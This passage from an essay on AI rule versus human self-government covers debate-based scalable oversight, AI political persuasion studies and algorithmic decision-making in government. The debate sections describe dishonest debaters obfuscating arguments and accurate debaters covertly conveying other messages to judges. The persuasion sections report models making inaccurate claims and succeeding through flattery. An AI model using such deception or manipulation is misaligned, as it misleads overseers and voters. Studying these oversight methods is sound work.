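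Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He doesn't want AI to govern, but he distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks giving AI more autonomy in such tasks is often clearly desirable and would save many lives.

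The distinction makes sense for his examples, because someone else sets the goal. It is harder to apply inside a government, where a task such as setting interest rates involves a choice between values. An AI system that decided which people to reward, as in *Machines of Loving Grace*, would come very close to governing. And automating a single task removed the benefits officers' authority.

Amodei's rivals put their positions more simply. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, and that Mustafa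 Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The complaint seems partly fair, since all these companies sell systems that act with growing autonomy. But the companies compete, so each has a commercial reason to criticize the others.

Commentators disagree about how far to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements, and calls the original report uncharitable because any AI system that writes software already makes some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. The reporting is decent evidence that some of Anthropic's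 staff expect a handover and would often welcome one, but it isn't evidence that the company has decided to carry one out.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and thinks voters would refuse if asked. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's private beliefs. If AI should be subject to democratic processes, the decision to build it seems a natural place to start. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Amodei does want legislation and has listed five things it should include.

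### Whether AI can replace politics at all

Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think much of this debate rests on a myth. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe large AI models as a way of organising relations among people, much like markets and bureaucracies, and deny that the models are becoming agents. Markets reduce a product to a price, bureaucracies reduce people to categories, and language models similarly condense an enormous body of text. Every such summary leaves things out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

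They give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could then blend good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better price, at the farmers' expense. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain.

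An AI system that sorted benefit claims would provoke the same kind of quarrel, and a more intelligent system wouldn't end it, because the two sides want different things. Models that do well on average tend to do worse on rare cases, sometimes without warning, so people in unusual circumstances would still need somebody to complain to. For these reasons, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will give rulers a bureaucracy without human friction.

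Their view that language models only "loosely approximate human reasoning" looks dated after the mathematical breakthroughs that Mills mentions, but the point about conflict doesn't rely on it. Still, that point doesn't refute the argument that AI advice becomes AI rule, because people can keep quarrelling about a system that none of them controls. The Chicago farmers show how hard it is to win such a quarrel when the system's workings are obscure.

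Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that every landmark in computing has provoked anguish about democracy. In 1984 the political theorist Langdon Winner described a divide between "computer romantics", who dreamed that the next advance would finally fulfil computing's democratic promise, and sceptics like himself. Lazar and Cuéllar emphasise rebuilding institutions. In the benefits office, this might mean paying some officers to keep deciding claims without AI, and letting claimants appeal to them. Some decisions would then be slower, and some worse. Sorota would accept this, and even occasional gridlock, for the sake of freedom.

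## Whether citizens can check, resist and overrule AI advisers

Citizens can rely on AI advice without being ruled by AI if they can tell good advice from bad, resist being talked into things by a persuasive system, and keep using their power to say no. Those who hope AI will strengthen democracy expect people to manage this with decent tools, while those who fear algocracy expect them to fail, as would many supporters of handover. Researchers have tested all three abilities to some extent, but mostly on small tasks and with AI systems weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

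### Judging an adviser who knows more than you

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, judge the work of more capable AI systems. Researchers have studied one of these methods, debate, in particular detail. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Debate is a version of Christiano's competition between rival parties' experts, with AI systems as the experts.

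In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Those who could question a single AI adviser that had the story, but argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 78% of the time. Those who judged a debate between two advisers with the story, one arguing for each answer, were right 88% of the time. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

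These conditions were favourable because the debaters knew more only by having a text that the judges lacked, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges could not check a forecast of the effect of next year's interest rates this way, because no text contains the answer.

Later experiments came closer to political questions, and the gains were smaller. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge disputed factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser, again assigned a side at random, barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Despite this small average change, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

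Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. About half began with a false belief about the subject and half with a true one. They chose between two statements, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than chance, while a single adviser again didn't help.

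Carro and colleagues reached 65.3% accuracy by combining several people's separate judgements and giving more weight to confident ones. Having people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. This fits the earlier arithmetic about juries, in which a group gains most when its members judge independently.

Citizens might instead leave the judging to a weaker AI system they already trust. Carro and colleagues found that this worked for some models but not others. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the AI system under supervision grew stronger. Rost's argument implies this trend, and nobody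 has tested how far it continues.

### What debate can and can't guarantee

Debate can fail when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know that one exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that this tactic, called an obfuscated argument, emerged in experiments without anyone planning it. They designed a form of debate that defeats it, but only for questions that have an argument that small changes in the sub-claims wouldn't overturn.

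*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this design by letting a debater win by showing that the opponent's argument is fragile, meaning that one small error would change its conclusion. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and an AI called Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A rival AI, Bob, who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, Bob can win by pointing out that Alice's answer depends on every one of the 50. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters.

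This could save people a lot of work. Suppose each paper's conclusion depends on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. Checking everything would take nearly a million human judgements. With a one in four chance at each of the three levels, one debate would catch a lie one time in 64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it with 95% probability.

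However, a correct argument also loses under these rules if it is fragile. Economic forecasts often depend heavily on one or two assumptions, such as how quickly firms raise their prices when costs go up. The debate would reject such a forecast unless the AI could find a less fragile argument for it. Somebody must also judge the final sub-claim correctly, and the proofs assume that people can.

### Proofs, policies and feedback

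Mathematics has a much stronger check. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on it, as long as they trust the checking program and understand the theorem's statement. No program can verify in this way that an interest rate plan will bring down inflation with few job losses, because that depends on how millions of people will behave and on how many losses count as few.

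Even when a theorem has been verified, people still have to judge what to do about it. In November 2026 Anthropic published results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a leading way of protecting data against future quantum computers, along with proofs checked in the program Lean. One result was a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two US encryption standards. Lean could establish that the theorem was true, but not whether banks and governments should change their plans.

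The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 specialists, reviewed the results. Anthropic had shared them with several members on 16 November, and two weeks later the panel issued its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that breaking the current standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with older attacks, which are already far from practical. The panel expected the attack to improve, so it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support and make it easy to replace any one method. It also urged standards bodies to approve alternatives built on different mathematics.

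The chain of partial understanding that Christiano describes worked here. The panel could follow the model, and a specialist journalist could follow the panel. The journalist, Otto (2026), told readers in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind the standards. But the conditions were favourable, because the developer disclosed the results before publishing them, a computer had checked the proofs, and the specialists had learned their field before AI could do much of their work.

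Outside mathematics, people learn which advisers to trust mainly by finding out later who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. When participants did not get this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better.

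Public policy provides poor feedback. Inflation may fall two years after a rate rise for unrelated reasons, and nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done. Citizens may therefore be more like the participants who never learned the answers. Governments could improve the feedback by making AI advisers record short-term forecasts that can soon be checked, although accurate short-term forecasts wouldn't guarantee good advice on longer-term questions.

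It would also help if AI systems declined to answer when they didn't know. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead. Suppose a model knew the answer to 80% of questions and guessed wrongly on half of the rest. It would give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and users couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The differences between models suggest that guessing depends partly on how developers train them, so buyers, including governments, could demand models that guess less.

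### Whether AI advisers can steer voters

Critics of algocracy worry that an AI system could shape what citizens want as well as what they believe, and so influence the aims that were supposed to remain theirs. Optimists reply that voters have strong loyalties and hear from many sources. Two large studies suggest that conversations with AI change political opinions more than most campaign material does.

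In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, somewhat more than a third of the effect of such conversations remained. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the training and prompting that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

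In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' views of real candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, with around 1,500 and 2,100 participants, the effects on opposition voters were closer to ten points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

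More recent research does not suggest a smaller effect. Jones and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 in which AI influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters did. In their own work, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% versus 65%), and flattery was the strategy most associated with success.

None of these experiments shows that AI has changed the result of an election. A four-point move on a scale of support doesn't mean a four-point swing in votes, since most people who become slightly less hostile to a candidate still vote against them. Participants also agreed to the conversations, whereas few Trump supporters would choose to spend ten minutes with a Harris campaign chatbot. And if both campaigns had chatbots, the effects might partly cancel out, much as a second debater limits the damage a single adviser can do.

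The greater danger probably comes from an assistant that people already use for everything else. Suppose 40% of voters consulted the same assistant and it led one in 50 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That would be 0.8% of all voters, enough to change the margin by 1.6 points and decide a close election. Few users would notice an effect that small.

Fact-checking wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can make accurate enough claims, win the debate and still convey something else to the judge, because it has some freedom in what it reports. Each round can convey very little, but the total grows with the number of rounds. An assistant could likewise be right about inflation every time, yet tend to pick supporting facts that embarrass one party. Researchers could look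 for this by comparing thousands of its answers, but its developer controls access to them.

### Whether people want to keep the decision, and use it

Most people say they don't want AI to take political decisions for them. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 US adults about things that AI systems might do. Only 8% were in favour of letting them "recommend how people should vote", and 73% were against. Opinion on investment and financial advice was much more even, at 39% to 34%. So people don't object to AI advice in general, but they seem to treat a vote as something they ought to decide for themselves. Even so, a voter who would reject a recommended candidate might happily ask the same system which party's tax plan makes sense.

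*Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports another poll, in which the US firm Blue Rose Research asked people about a more distant future where they would live comfortably, like well-cared-for "pet dogs", and leave almost all work and decisions to AI. Two thirds rejected it. The comparison with dogs encourages that answer, but six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that would prevent harm. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls an earlier AI survey by the same firm a messaging document for the Democratic Party, so it would be useful for another pollster to repeat these questions. ITIF is a think tank with its own interests, since technology companies help to fund it.

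People's answers to such questions are also weak evidence of what they will do. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it gets worse. Someone can sincerely oppose rule by AI and still take its advice on each decision.

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role, at least in name. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the government gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that the state's IT agency had built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said that Diella would gradually take over decisions about public tenders, a frequent source of corruption. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions. In Diella's case, a presidential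 decree made Rama legally responsible for creating and running it.

A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders itself, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. Rama continued to promote the project, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The case is poor evidence about rule by superior AI, since nobody has shown that Diella judges tenders better than an honest official would. But it supports Dahl's point that somebody has to choose the guardians, because an AI minister that can't be bribed is of limited use if the people who build and run it can be.

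Voters have had few chances to elect an AI. In the UK's 2024 general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to let a chatbot's users decide how he would vote in Parliament, and received 179 votes.

Officials who work with algorithms provide better evidence about whether people use a power to overrule. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). This low rate is what we would expect if the argument about blame and habit is right, but it doesn't prove blind deference, because an accurate system would also seldom need correcting. The effective check came from Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against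 part of the system's legal basis in 2018. The government abandoned the system the following year.

Staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where they use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were more likely to go against the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they had read the reports and could see that the scores didn't fit them.

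Officials therefore seem able to catch errors when they have information of their own and the confidence to use it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends that the official and the AI system judge each case separately and that a person approve the final choice. This would help preserve officials' independent information and confidence. It keeps them in practice and avoids asking someone who has already seen the AI's answer to work out whether it is wrong. However, governments would have to pay people to judge every case in full, and many buy AI to avoid that expense.
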